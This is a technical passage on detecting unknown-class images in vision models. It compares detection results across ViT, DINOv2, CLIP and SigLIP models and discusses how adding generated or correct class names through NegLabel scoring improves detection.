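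A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many unknown images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a 305-million-parameter ViT, on ImageNet-OOD and reached an AUROC of 0.962, but the detector accepted 18.8% of the unknown images. That AUROC is higher than the oracle's on the largest DINOv2 model (below 0.95), so the oracle's error is a limit of that model's features, not of the task. However, EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k labels, so it had probably learned many of the supposedly unknown classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues also reported the best of 21 scores and left out ambiguous known images.

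A detector can look almost perfect on benchmarks whose unknown images differ greatly from the known ones, yet miss new classes within the same domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis score to frozen features from DINOv2's ViT-S/14. With satellite photographs as the known images, the detector accepted as known 0.2% of images from other domains but 65% of those showing unknown types of land use. With colon tissue images as the known set, the figures were 0.35% and 100%. The test covered only a small ViT, and a larger one might do better.

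Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from the 655 mislabelled validation images. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. These images are harder than most images of unknown classes that a system would receive, because people had already mistaken them for known classes. The table gives each model's best result.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | FPR@95 | AUROC |
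|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 87 | 69.0% | 0.814 |
| EVA02-L, fine-tuned | 305 | 65.0% | 0.842 |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 1,100 | 68.7% | 0.775 |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 6,700 | 64.4% | 0.810 |

DINOv3-7B has 77 times as many parameters as ViT-B/16, but its FPR@95 is only 4.6 points lower, which could be due to chance with 655 images. Its AUROC is no better. The models also differ in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from size, but any benefit here is small.

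### Telling the detector what else an image might show

Image-text models such as CLIP offer a way to provide the missing information about unknown classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared each image with the names of the 1,000 known classes and with a list of other names. Their score, taken from an existing method called NegLabel, is the known names' share of the total similarity:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

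Here $t_c$ is a known name, $\hat t_m$ is an added one, and $a$ increases with the similarity between the image and the name. The added names came from prompting a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, which left about 19,600 names after filtering. An oracle version used the correct names of the 522 unknown classes in the test.

| FPR@95 | No added names | Generated names | Correct names |
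|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |

Replacing CLIP-B/16 with the larger CLIP-L/14 lowered FPR@95 by 3 points without added names, 10 points with generated names and 12 points with the correct names. The larger model's features separated known from unknown images much better, but the ordinary scores reflected little of that improvement.

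These results support Li and colleagues' claim that a detector needs information about the alternatives. They also make the problem look easier to solve than the word "irreducible" suggests, because a language model can supply useful guesses without seeing any unknown images. However, giving the detector the correct names makes the task unrealistically easy, because those names match the test exactly and leave out everything else a system might encounter.

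Guesses about unknown classes help less when they cover only a few possibilities. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a broad set of extra images. This improved detection on most datasets of unknown classes, but accuracy on shifted images of known classes fell by over 10%. Adding class names to an image-text model avoids that drop because it doesn't require retraining.
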